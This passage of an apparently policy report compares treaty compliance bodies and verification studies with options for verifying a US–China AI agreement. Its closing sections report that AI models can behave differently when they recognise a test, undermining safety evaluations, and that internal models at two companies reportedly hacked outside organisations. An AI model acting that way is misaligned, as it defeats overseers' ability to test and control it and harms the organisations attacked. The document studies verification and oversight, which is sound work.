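| What outsiders could examine | The building itself, in 1987 | A launch canister, in January 2019 |
| What Moscow would lose by complying | One unfinished radar | Several battalions of working missiles |
| What Moscow could gain by complying | A treaty to cut strategic arms | Little beyond the INF Treaty itself |
| End | Soviet concession, 1989 | End of the treaty, 2019 |

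Podvig and Woolf attribute the difference mainly to two conditions that were present in the Krasnoyarsk dispute but not in the 9M729 dispute: the two governments had a common understanding of the facts, and by the end both wanted to preserve and extend arms control.

Shared facts were not enough to settle the radar dispute. American and Soviet officials agreed privately about the radar by the end of 1986, yet Moscow took almost three more years to concede. Russia must also have known the facts about its own missile, and Podvig and Woolf themselves think it virtually certain that Russia knew which missile the Americans meant. The governments lacked a set of facts that both would *acknowledge*. A government is more likely to acknowledge awkward facts when it already wants a settlement, so the first condition depends partly on the second.

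The wish to keep a treaty is hard to measure. Both governments said until the end that they were committed to the INF Treaty. Inferring otherwise from the treaty's collapse alone would be circular, but there is earlier evidence. Russia had expressed reservations about the treaty, and President Trump said when announcing the withdrawal that China, which had never joined, was free to build the same missiles. In 1988, by contrast, before Moscow gave way, each side already had something to gain from the next treaty. The RS-24 missile case also fits the explanation, since both governments wanted to avoid a quarrel and their commission found a way to do so, although Russia kept the extra warheads.

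How much each government had to give up probably mattered at least as much. The radar was unfinished and useless for missile defence, so the Soviets gave up little by demolishing it. On the American view of the facts, Russia would have had to give up a lot to comply over the 9M729. The treaty banned every launcher of a type that had fired an illegal missile, and Podvig inferred from Ryabkov's remarks that the United States believed Russia had tested the 9M729 from a vehicle it used for many other missiles. Downs and colleagues would expect a government to resist the correction that required the larger sacrifice. The two cases can't show which explanation is better, because the correction that required the smaller sacrifice also came with a reward.

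### Inspections that nobody requests

The INF Treaty no longer provided for inspections when the dispute began. The Chemical Weapons Convention does, but its members still bypass them. An accused government has no right to refuse a challenge inspection of any site the accuser names on its territory. The executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention, can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of the council's members vote against it within 12 hours.

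No government has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, although several have accused others of keeping chemical weapons. The right to request one may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much. Accusers have several reasons to hesitate. An accuser must name the site, which reveals some of what it knows. The host may hide or remove the evidence before the inspectors get inside. If they find nothing, the accused government can say that international inspectors have cleared it, even if the accuser still believes it is guilty. The accused can also request an inspection in return. And after so many years without a request, making one would look like a grave step.

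In Syria's case, governments negotiated a special arrangement instead. Syria had not joined the convention when a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, and the United States threatened air strikes. Within weeks, the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed on a plan for Syria's disarmament, Syria joined the convention, and the UN Security Council endorsed the plan. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The arrangement also let inspectors visit any site that another member named, unless the organisation's head thought the visit unwarranted, so it provided much of what a challenge inspection would have.

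That bargain between two outside powers strengthened the formal system, because the organisation's inspectors carried it out. But afterwards inspectors kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration and chemical attacks continued, yet nobody requested a challenge inspection. The organisation's head sent fact-finding missions, and the Security Council set up a joint investigation, which Russia ended with its veto in 2017. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France. In 2018 the convention's members voted to let the organisation identify those responsible for attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Most of the questions about the declaration were still open when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

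These measures gave other governments a good deal of information and confirmed some of it. The measures did not bring about a full correction while Assad was in power, and there is little reason to think a challenge inspection would have, because he had Russia's protection and was fighting for survival.

### Trade complaints that stay in committee

Governments at the World Trade Organization (WTO) handle far more complaints informally, and with much less fuss, than through its formal procedure for legal disputes, in which a panel can rule against a member. Two standing committees, one for technical regulations and one for food safety and animal and plant health, let members complain without starting a case. These informal complaints therefore go through a standing body instead of bypassing it.

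A government that plans a new rule affecting trade, such as a limit on pesticide residues in fruit, must normally notify the other members and give them time to comment, usually 60 days. If another government still objects, it can raise a "specific trade concern" at the committee's next meeting. Its delegate explains the problem, the other delegate answers, and the minutes record both. The two often meet privately as well. If nothing changes, the objecting government can raise the concern again at the following meeting, a few months later.

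Members had raised well over 1,000 such concerns by the early 2020s. Only about 100 legal disputes have cited either of the agreements the two committees administer, and some of these never came before a committee. So fewer than one concern in ten has become a legal dispute, and the true share is probably a few percent.

Concerns that never reach a panel are not always resolved in committee. Some exporters give up, and a poor country may not be able to afford a case. Members complained about the European Union's main chemicals law for more than a decade without anyone taking it to a panel. In the food safety committee, members have reported roughly half of the concerns as at least partly resolved, which is a respectable record for a body that cannot order members to act.

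The threat of a legal case presumably helps, but it has weakened. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so a government that loses a case can often block the ruling by filing an appeal that no one can hear. WTO members have kept bringing concerns to the committees anyway.

The committees have some advantages that the missile negotiators lacked. Draft regulations are public, so a government can complain about one without revealing secrets. The ministry that wrote the draft can change it without admitting a breach. And most delegates expect to need a favour themselves at a later meeting.

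### When the outside route helps

Going outside a commission helps most when the result comes back to it. Gorbachev's letter enforced the ABM Treaty as written, and the bargain over Syria gave international inspectors new powers and a list of sites to visit. In both cases leaders made a decision that delegates could not, and the formal agreement was stronger afterwards.

The timing of a public accusation also matters. American delegates had raised the Krasnoyarsk radar in the commission before their government published the accusation, and they kept raising it there. By the time the INF commission discussed the 9M729, the United States had been publicly accusing Russia for two years, and Russia had been denying it for just as long. Delegates on either side would have had to contradict their own governments to make progress. An earlier meeting would at least have tested Russia's answers before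 both governments had so much pride at stake, though it might not have saved the treaty.

A commission can survive if its members settle a few large matters elsewhere, but it becomes a formality if they take every important matter elsewhere and never bring back a decision, an agreed fact or a new task for it.

### Chips and copied models

The US–China AI dialogue began without the two subjects that divide the countries most. One is American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese officials protested against American restrictions at the Geneva talks in 2024, as Keaten and Chan reported. Before the September 2026 summit, however, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.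 The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* also reported that Greer said export controls weren't on the agenda for AI.

Both reports paraphrase Greer. Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026) quotes him directly about the leaders' meeting in Beijing that May: "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting."

American officials dealt with chips through export licences instead. Around the time of the Beijing meeting, they cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, though none had received the chips, according to The Standard's *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks*. The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* reports that officials had been able to approve such sales case by case since January. Greer called it China's "sovereign decision" whether to let the chips in.

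Licences suit both governments in some ways. Washington can relax or tighten its rules without giving Beijing a formal say. Beijing, which worries about depending on American chips, can discourage purchases without publicly rejecting an offer. But one government decides on a licence alone and can usually reverse its decision, and the two sides have no agreed record of what either expects in return.

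The other excluded subject is the copying of AI models. In "distillation", a developer trains a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. American officials, security agencies and AI companies accuse Chinese firms of doing this systematically with American models. Beijing calls the accusation groundless and has promised to retaliate if Washington targets Chinese AI companies, The Business Times reports.

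As in the dispute over the 9M729 missile, publishing the best evidence would make detection harder. That evidence would probably be an American company's records of suspicious accounts and the questions they sent, which would show copiers how to avoid being caught. But the two governments have no agreement that forbids distillation, so even conclusive evidence would not establish a breach for the dialogue to discuss.

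Brookings recommended in July 2026 that the talks keep to shared technical risks and leave out export controls and Chinese access to American models. This is sensible advice for a new and fragile channel. If delegates had to discuss chips at every meeting, they might never get to what to do about a runaway AI agent, and they can compare testing methods without agreeing on who may buy an H200.

However, the separation limits what the officials in the dialogue can bargain with. Washington got the Krasnoyarsk radar demolished by linking its complaint to a treaty that Moscow wanted. Chips are probably the most valuable thing it could offer China for a concession on AI safety, but the officials in the dialogue cannot offer them. Trump and Xi can still make such a trade themselves, and the dialogue could then carry it out, as the inspectors did in Syria. If they instead settle each quarrel over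 chips or copying with a licence, a threat or a private understanding, the dialogue will be left with the subjects on which the two governments already agree.

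## What comparative studies show

Lawyers and historians mostly write about commissions that failed badly or succeeded unexpectedly, so the famous cases are a poor guide to how commissions usually perform. Statistical studies compare hundreds of treaties, or follow the members of one treaty for decades. The best of these studies cover treaties on rivers and torture. Far fewer cover arms control, and AI agreements are too new for anyone to have measured their effects this way.

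### River treaties and armed disputes

In *Weathering climate change*, Tir and Stinnett (2012) followed pairs of countries that had signed at least one of 315 river agreements since 1950. They gave each agreement a point for each of four features: monitoring of the river, a dispute procedure, an enforcement procedure, and an international organisation with some authority over the agreement. For every later year, they recorded whether the pair began a militarised dispute, in which one country threatens, displays or uses force against the other. This gave them 6,620 yearly observations.

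Pairs with better-equipped agreements had fewer disputes. The article puts the reduction at 23 per cent for one feature and 71 per cent for all four, compared with an agreement that has none. These figures look too high, because they do not fit the article's own regression table. In that table each feature multiplies the odds of a dispute by e^(−0.173), so four features multiply them by

e^(−0.692) ≈ 0.50.

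Halving the odds of an event reduces its probability by at most half. A separate calculation in the article, for pairs with a typical amount of water, also gives 50 per cent. A reduction of about half would still be large.

The study counted disputes over other issues, such as borders, as well as those over water, so a river treaty could get credit for peace that had some other cause. Tir and Stinnett defend this choice by arguing that quarrels over a river can sour relations generally. They also argue that institutions help most where water is scarce, but their statistical test for this was not significant, so the pattern may be due to chance.

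The scoring is also crude. A monitoring clause counts for the same as an international organisation, so the total cannot show which of them was responsible for any effect. Only 7 per cent of the treaties had enforcement provisions, so few can have had all four features.

The absence of armed disputes between countries doesn't show that they are complying with a water treaty, since one may still be taking more water than it promised. A treaty can also keep working despite armed conflict, as the Indus Waters Treaty did through several wars between India and Pakistan.

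### The selection effect

The selection effect that Downs and colleagues describe could distort any study of this kind, because the members of agreements with commissions, reporting and dispute procedures might have behaved well without them.

Suppose 200 pairs of countries each share a river. Half are friendly, with a 5 per cent chance of an armed dispute in a decade, and half are hostile, with a 25 per cent chance. Setting up a joint commission does not change either chance. But friendly countries find it easier to set one up, so 80 friendly pairs do so and only 20 hostile pairs do.

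| | Friendly pairs | Hostile pairs | Disputes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a commission | 80 pairs, 4 disputes | 20 pairs, 5 disputes | 9 among 100 pairs |
| Without a commission | 20 pairs, 1 dispute | 80 pairs, 20 disputes | 21 among 100 pairs |

A researcher who compared only the totals would find 57 per cent fewer disputes among pairs with a commission, even though the commissions did nothing.

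The bias can also make a useful commission look harmful. Suppose a commission halves the risk of a dispute, but hostile countries set up more commissions because they need them more, so that 80 hostile pairs and 20 friendly ones have them. The pairs with a commission would then have a dispute rate of 10.5 per cent, against 9 per cent for the rest.

Tir and Stinnett think rivers are closer to the second case. They cite earlier research which found that water scarcity made countries more likely to sign river treaties and to include more features in them, while a history of conflict predicted neither. The effect of treaty design also remained when they estimated signing and fighting together.

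Researchers can reduce the bias in several ways, the simplest of which is to compare similar pairs. In the first example, friendly pairs have a 5 per cent dispute rate with or without a commission, so the apparent benefit disappears once researchers separate them from the hostile pairs.

Another method gives more weight to unusual cases. In the first example, a hostile pair had a 20 per cent chance of setting up a commission, so each hostile pair with a commission counts five times. A friendly pair had an 80 per cent chance, so each friendly pair with a commission counts 1.25 times. After weighting, both rows of the table represent 100 friendly and 100 hostile pairs, and both have a dispute rate of 15 per cent.

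A third method is to model the decision to join a treaty together with later conduct, as *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* does for the UN Convention Against Torture. It does so because the two may have the same causes, so testing them separately can mislead.

The first two methods work only if the researcher can observe what makes a pair friendly or hostile, and the third requires assumptions about what the researcher can't observe. Data sets rarely record a government's private intentions. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, modelled a dictator who signs the convention intending to break it, to show opponents that repression will continue even if it damages the regime's reputation. For governments like that, signing would predict worse conduct.

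### Which river provisions help

Mitchell and Zawahri (2015), in *The effectiveness of treaty design in addressing water disputes*, studied countries already in a diplomatic disagreement over a shared river. They tested each treaty feature separately, which avoids the problem with a single score.

Provisions for exchanging information and for enforcement did the most to keep these disagreements from becoming militarised, and also made negotiations more likely to succeed. Enforcement provisions were associated with better compliance with the resulting agreements. Countries that belonged to a river commission together were more likely to have militarised disputes and less willing to accept settlement by outsiders, but more likely to reach agreement when they negotiated.

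Countries with difficult rivers may be the ones that create commissions, as in the second example above, so an association between commissions and disputes does not show that commissions cause them. A commission may also settle the easy disagreements before they become diplomatic claims, leaving only the hard ones for researchers to count.

Armed disputes over rivers are also rare. One version of the Issue Correlates of War (ICOW) river claims data contains 82 claims between pairs of countries and 190 attempts to settle them peacefully, but only 19 militarised disputes. If the 2015 study used similar data, there were few armed disputes from which to estimate the separate effects of five treaty features.

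*Climate change, conflict, and cooperation* (2015) measured how much countries cooperated rather than whether they fought. Pairs of countries whose treaties had more institutional mechanisms cooperated more, and here too some mechanisms seemed to matter more than others.

The most recent comparison is narrower but examines more closely how the bodies work. In *The Effectiveness of Joint Basin Institutions in Managing International Water Disputes*, Zawahri, Schmeier and McCracken (2025) studied the Mekong River Commission, the Permanent Indus Commission and the Joint Water Committee for the Euphrates and Tigris. They argue that data exchange, notification and conflict resolution each help at a different stage of a dispute. This is plausible and might explain why studies that measure one effect at one moment have different results. But three cases are too few to estimate an average effect,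 and other commissions may work differently.

Much of the statistical evidence also stops too early to include recent departures. New Security Beat describes a trend of declining participation, noting that Egypt moved out of the Nile Basin Initiative in 2010, Kyrgyzstan froze its membership of the Aral Sea fund in 2016, and Guinea briefly withdrew from the Senegal River organisation in 2023. These few cases, spread over more than a decade, are thin evidence for a trend, but a sample that ends around 2000 includes none of them.

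### Data that treaties promise and data that countries send

Gerlak, Lautze and Giordano (2011), in *Water resources data and information exchange in transboundary water treaties*, examined every available agreement on shared waters signed between 1900 and 2007. There were 287, and most had some mechanism for exchanging data or information, according to a summary by the research institute IISD (2013) of their follow-up paper. They also found a link between democracy and data exchange.

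Tir and Stinnett found monitoring provisions in only 47 per cent of the treaties they studied. Gerlak and colleagues' count was different, probably because they included many kinds of data exchange and covered a different period. Neither count shows whether anybody sent the data.

Mukuyu, Lautze and colleagues (2020), in *The devil's in the details*, examined how data was exchanged in practice in 25 international river basins. A reasonable proportion of the basins exchanged some data, but it was often limited in range and exchanged irregularly.

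This gap complicates the finding that information exchange prevents armed disputes, because the finding is based on what treaties provide for. If many countries with a data clause send little, the studies may understate the effect of real exchange. Alternatively, the clause may mainly be a sign that two countries got on well enough to write one. The treaty texts alone cannot show which explanation is right.

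### Reports to the torture committee

The strongest evidence that routine reporting changes conduct comes from human rights treaties. Parties to the Convention Against Torture must report within a year of joining and at least every four years after that. A committee of independent experts then questions the government's representatives and publishes recommendations.

Emilie Hafner-Burton, a political scientist, wrote that the system's reports often seem to lead to nothing that matters, and Eric Posner, a law professor, has described the system as breaking down under its own weight. The record of late reports supports their criticism. At the end of 2017, 25 of the convention's 162 parties had never submitted their first report, and another 37 had at least one later report overdue. Somalia's first report was 26 years late.

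In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) cited these critics and tested the claim that reporting achieves nothing. They followed 154 parties from 1988 to 2014 and measured conduct with a score for protection from torture, killings, disappearances and similar abuses. The score adjusts for a problem that affects all monitoring. Investigators find more abuse as they look harder, so a country's record can appear to worsen while its conduct stays the same or improves.

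A single round of reporting and review had an effect barely distinguishable from zero, but a country's history of reviews mattered more. A country that went through one additional round scored about 0.235 points higher two years later than a country that did not. For comparison, Ukraine's score rose by 0.185 points in the year after the Orange Revolution of 2004. The effect of an additional round is modest, but large for a procedure that has no power to impose penalties.

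To deal with selection, Creamer and Simmons used the weighting method described above, with information on wealth, democracy, past conduct and commitment to other treaties. They then tested how large a hidden difference would have to be to undermine the result, and the margin was not very large. If the countries that took part were already better by about 0.1 points, for reasons missing from the data, the effect would no longer be statistically significant.

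Hidden differences are quite possible, because countries do not report at random. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), an earlier article by the same researchers, found that reporting depended heavily on what neighbouring countries did, on a government's commitment to human rights and on its administrative capacity. But the parties that never reported began with better scores than the rest and were later overtaken, which would be surprising if only well-behaved governments reported.

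Government reports probably have their effect mainly through people within the reporting country. Between 2007 and 2014, the UN Committee against Torture typically received more than five reports from outside organisations for each government report, and its members used these outside reports to question officials. Newspapers in 15 Latin American countries wrote more about the Convention against Torture around the time of a review. In 2009 the committee told Chile to bring its legal definition of torture into line with the convention. Legislators repeatedly cited the recommendation, and Chile passed a law in 2016, but it left out the article that would have ruled out amnesties and time limits for torture.

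*The Proof Is in the Process* (2019) describes three routes to improvement besides domestic pressure: officials adopt the treaty's norms, governments learn and build capacity, and the law develops.

These results do not transfer easily to the biological weapons reports, most of which are closed to the public, or to the AI companies' reports to the OECD, which nobody questions the companies about. In the torture study, self-reporting includes a public report, rival reports and a hearing before experts. Creamer and Simmons also expect the process to have less effect in stable autocracies, where people risk repression if they mobilise. A reporting duty on AI would therefore probably produce less domestic pressure in China than in the United States.

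### Treaties of every kind

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to combine the evidence from all fields. They searched 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations among 24,096 records, as the lead researcher recounted for Democracy Without Borders. They pooled the results of the 82 better studies.

The review found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed any potential to improve these weaker treaties, while transparency provisions, such as a duty to report, showed none.

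This counts against consultative commissions, which have no enforcement power, and supports the enforcement view over the managerial one. But the review also found that effective treaties worked through socialisation and shared norms rather than longer-term legal processes, and the managerial view gives norms an important place.

Pooling has its own weaknesses. The 224 evaluations cover a tiny share of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, probably those with convenient data. Each evaluation has its own selection problems, and averaging biased estimates does not necessarily remove the bias. Part of the gap between the two fields may come from measurement, since customs officers routinely record trade while torturers hide what they do. Enforcement mechanisms are also uncommon outside trade, at least if river treaties are typical. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier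 and Hoffman were suitably cautious in telling policymakers that enforcement "could" make other treaties more effective.

### Why treaties have dispute clauses

It is hard to judge whether a dispute clause works without knowing why negotiators included it. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied why negotiators include such clauses, using a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection. A random sample is useful because it includes ordinary agreements that case studies tend to overlook.

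Koremenos found dispute clauses in about half of the agreements, and more often where cooperation was harder, for example because the parties could gain by cheating, might later regret the commitment, or faced an uncertain future. Governments apparently do not add such clauses just for show, since they would then be as common in easy agreements as in hard ones.

Her result makes the selection effect harder to correct. If states tend to put dispute clauses in hard agreements, agreements with clauses should see more trouble than those without, even if every clause helps. Her result is still compatible with Downs and colleagues, because states may avoid the hardest subjects and then put the clauses into the hardest agreements they are still willing to sign.

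Koremenos measured whether agreements contained a clause, not whether governments used it or whether it worked. Governments may rarely invoke a clause because it deters breaches, because nobody trusts it, or because nothing went wrong, and a count of texts would be the same in all three cases.

### Who inspects in arms control

The newest figures on arms control come from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, where about 60 specialists and students worked with its treaty data for two days in April 2026. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) analyses 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

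Treaties between two states relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time and on an institution's inspectors 4.9 per cent. In treaties with many members, institutions supplied the inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference to practicality, because two governments can organise visits to each other but hundreds of mutual visits would be very hard to coordinate. They add that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

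All ten clauses that protect national technical means from interference, and all seven that ban concealment, were in two-party treaties. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of the parties' own inspectors.

Earlier two-party treaties therefore offer little precedent for an outside inspectorate in an agreement between the United States and China. The figures count treaty provisions, not whether inspectors got in, found anything or changed anyone's conduct, so they do not show that such an inspectorate would work worse. For example, they include the right to a challenge inspection of a chemical site, although no government has ever used it.

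In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues used the same data to score 31 agreements on the strength of their verification. The score combines the number of mechanisms, how much access inspectors get, how independent they are, whether inspections happen automatically, whether the treaty covers national technical means, and which phases it covers. Users can change the weight of each component and see how the ranking changes, which is candid but also shows how much depends on the weights. A score like this would be the same for New START in 2011, when inspectors made all their permitted visits, and in 2022, when they made none.

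### Where the findings conflict

| Study | What it compared | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tir and Stinnett | Signatories of 315 river agreements | Militarised disputes on any subject | Risk about half as high with all four features |
| Mitchell and Zawahri | Countries already disagreeing over a river | Militarised disputes, settlements and compliance | Information exchange and enforcement help; commissions have mixed results |
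| Mukuyu and colleagues | 25 river basins | Data that countries exchanged | Often limited and irregular |
| Creamer and Simmons | 154 parties to the torture convention | Human rights score two years later | Up by 0.235 points with an additional review |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 82 evaluations from many fields | Whether treaties achieved their purpose | Mostly not, except in trade and finance |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | 99 mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties | None; provisions only | Two-party treaties rarely use institutional inspectors |

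The studies agree most about enforcement. The work on river disputes and the review of all fields both found that it helps or may help, though they used different data and measured different things. No study here clearly supports a commission that can only talk. The river scores combine commissions with monitoring and enforcement, so they don't show the effect of commissions alone. When Mitchell and Zawahri separated them, the results were mixed.

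The studies disagree most about whether sharing information helps. Mitchell and Zawahri found that exchanging information helps, and Creamer and Simmons found that repeated reporting does, but Hoffman and colleagues' review did not find the same promise in transparency provisions. Much of this disagreement may come from what each study compared. Evaluations of a treaty usually compare members with non-members, whereas Creamer and Simmons compared members that had gone through more reviews with members that had gone through fewer. A treaty could have little effect on its average member and still improve the conduct of members that are reviewed repeatedly.

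The outcomes differ as well. River data can prevent a dispute by showing a downstream government that drought, not its neighbour, has lowered the river. That would count as a success in a study of disputes but not in a study of compliance, because the upstream country need not change its conduct. A report on torture, by contrast, may lead to reform without easing relations between any two governments.

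None of the larger studies follows a concern through the four steps of oversight. The nearest figure is that states comply with roughly a third of the decisions UN human rights committees make on individual complaints, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Compliance with UN treaty body decisions*.

A similar study of arms control would need a list of every compliance question, including those a government considered but dropped, along with any answer and what happened next. The State Department's account of 14 questions in the Standing Consultative Commission is a start, but it comes from one side and leaves out suspicions the US government decided not to raise.

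## What these mechanisms could establish about AI development

No AI agreement is known to have produced a compliance question, so nobody could compile a list of them yet. How well a commission on AI would perform depends largely on what a suspicious government could find out for itself, which varies with what the agreement covers. The table lists five things negotiators might include.

| Subject | What a party could declare | What another party could check without help | What would rest on trust |
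|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Locations, power supply and number of chips | Large sites, from satellite images, permits and sales records | That no small or disguised sites exist |
| Large training runs | Place, dates and number of operations | That a large site is running, from its heat | What the chips computed |
| Safety test results | Scores, methods and the version tested | Results for released models, by repeating the tests | Results before release, and that the model behaved normally during the test |
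| Unreleased models used inside companies | That they exist, what they can do and who uses them | Almost nothing, unless a model escapes or an employee talks | Nearly everything |
| Research methods | Research plans and new techniques | Published papers and released models | That nobody is pursuing a banned method in private |

### Chips and data centres

Big data centres are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably find sites drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site that size sheds its heat through tall cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

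This estimate comes from one open study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better.

Analysts can also trace the chips through sales records and company documents. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, had linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had traced only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. After further tracing, about a million chips might remain unaccounted for, so nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000.

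A cluster of 10,000 is enough to matter. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might use 40 per cent of that. In a day, 10,000 of them would perform

10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ operations.

They would pass the 10²⁴-operation limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty within three days. In four weeks they would match the 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese model released in April 2026.

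The draft treaty allows at most 16 H100s outside monitored sites. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the compute limit, so that cap is sensible. But the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find is more than 600 times larger.

The best way to address this gap is to track new chips from the factory. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, and another, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. If every new chip were immediately registered and sent to a monitored site, anyone cheating could use only chips made earlier, and governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Each year without a register increases the number of chips they would have to search for.

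### What the chips are doing

A government that has found a data centre still does not know whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one, and detecting heat from the building does not help because both uses produce it.

Inspectors could learn more with the owner's help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates confirming that the declared work was what the company said it was from confirming that there was no undeclared work. For the first task, a developer would save records at intervals during training. Inspectors would then choose one stretch and rerun it on computers that both sides trust, to see whether they got the same result. The developer would have to commit to its records before it knew which stretch the inspectors would choose, as in New START's warhead inspections.

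For the second, inspectors would add up the computing that the declared jobs required and compare the total with the site's power use. If the meter readings suggested that a site ran at full capacity for 90 days but the declared jobs accounted for only 60, the developer would have to explain the other 30 days.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three rely on people and could start soon, but a determined government could probably evade the first three until engineers have done much more work on them. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise finds that the vast majority of the methods it covers need years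 of research before they can be used, and some participation by the inspected country.

Inspections of data centres are the main exception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as usable now, though they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An agreement signed next year could therefore use inspectors, but it would not yet have meters that both governments trusted.

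### Safety tests and unreleased models

Outsiders can repeat many safety tests once a model is on sale. Before then, they depend on the developer and any testers it invites. Outside evaluators, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit testing group METR, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. An agreement could require such tests and let the other side help choose the testers.

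Even then, officials would have to ask which version the testers saw. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells the model underlying Fable as Mythos 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, to organisations that pass its checks. A reassuring result for Fable might show little about what a Mythos customer can do.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that evaluators lack techniques that hold up against this. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but failing the test does not show that the model lacks it. Arms inspectors with a comparable problem could measure the neutrons a missile gave off to tell which type it was. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no equivalent instrument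 for AI. Researchers are trying to read models' internal workings directly, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

Unreleased models are even harder to oversee. A company can use one for months to write code and run experiments before announcing it. Anthropic has said that from August 2026 its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work and collaborated on more than 90 per cent, according to an article by Mark Sullivan that Asharq Al-Awsat published in Arabic. A model could therefore help build its successor before anyone outside the company has tested it.

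According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked outside organisations. If the models had stayed inside the companies' networks, foreign governments might have heard nothing. Evaluators can't help unless someone gives them the model.

A duty to declare internal models would still have some value. If a government had to list every internal model above an agreed size, a later leak about an unlisted one would be evidence of a breach, which it isn't today because no such duty exists.

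### Methods that need eight chips

Some negotiators might want to restrict research, since better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips. Eight H100s would cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices, and no known method could find every cluster of that size.

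However, many ideas that work on a few chips fail at a larger scale, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster, which others are more likely to notice. There are also fairly few people who can advance the frontier, perhaps tens of thousands.

Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms and considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most promising against secret projects. Governments could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, giving them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inside declared companies, software could review training code and report only whether it contained a banned method. A secret project might then invent such a method but be unable to use it on any large monitored cluster.

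These checks will weaken as AI takes over more research. A project with five human employees has at most five whistleblowers.

### How AI differs from missiles and rivers

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI to nuclear weapons. It argues that the differences between the two can be instructive too, because they help explain why a method that worked for missiles would fail for AI. This is a reply to critics, who often say that AI is too different from nuclear weapons for comparisons to be useful.

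One difference is that private companies hold most of the information. This may matter less than it seems, since governments can compel companies to share it once they decide to. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The Center for American Progress describes a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models that the Trump administration built up during 2026. An Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. Before the September talks, Chinese state television argued that Washington should subject its own companies to outside audits before asking China to accept rules. Audits would help meet that demand and give American officials reliable information to declare.

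The hardware is a more difficult problem because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, has no civilian use. An inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than detecting a chemical. Some agreements do manage dual use. The Indus Waters Treaty, for example, limits the size and position of dual-purpose dam gates. An AI agreement could similarly limit the size of training runs whatever their purpose, but this would stop some harmless work.

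Disclosure could also give away secrets. A model is easier to steal than a warhead, because anyone who copies its weights, the numbers that training produces, has the whole model. New START let hosts cover their warheads during a count, and Baker and colleagues want equipment that would analyse a company's data on the spot and release only the finding. But both sides would have to trust the equipment. Hatz describes research on nuclear safety cooperation which found that governments needed more trust and closer technical work to share more complex technologies.

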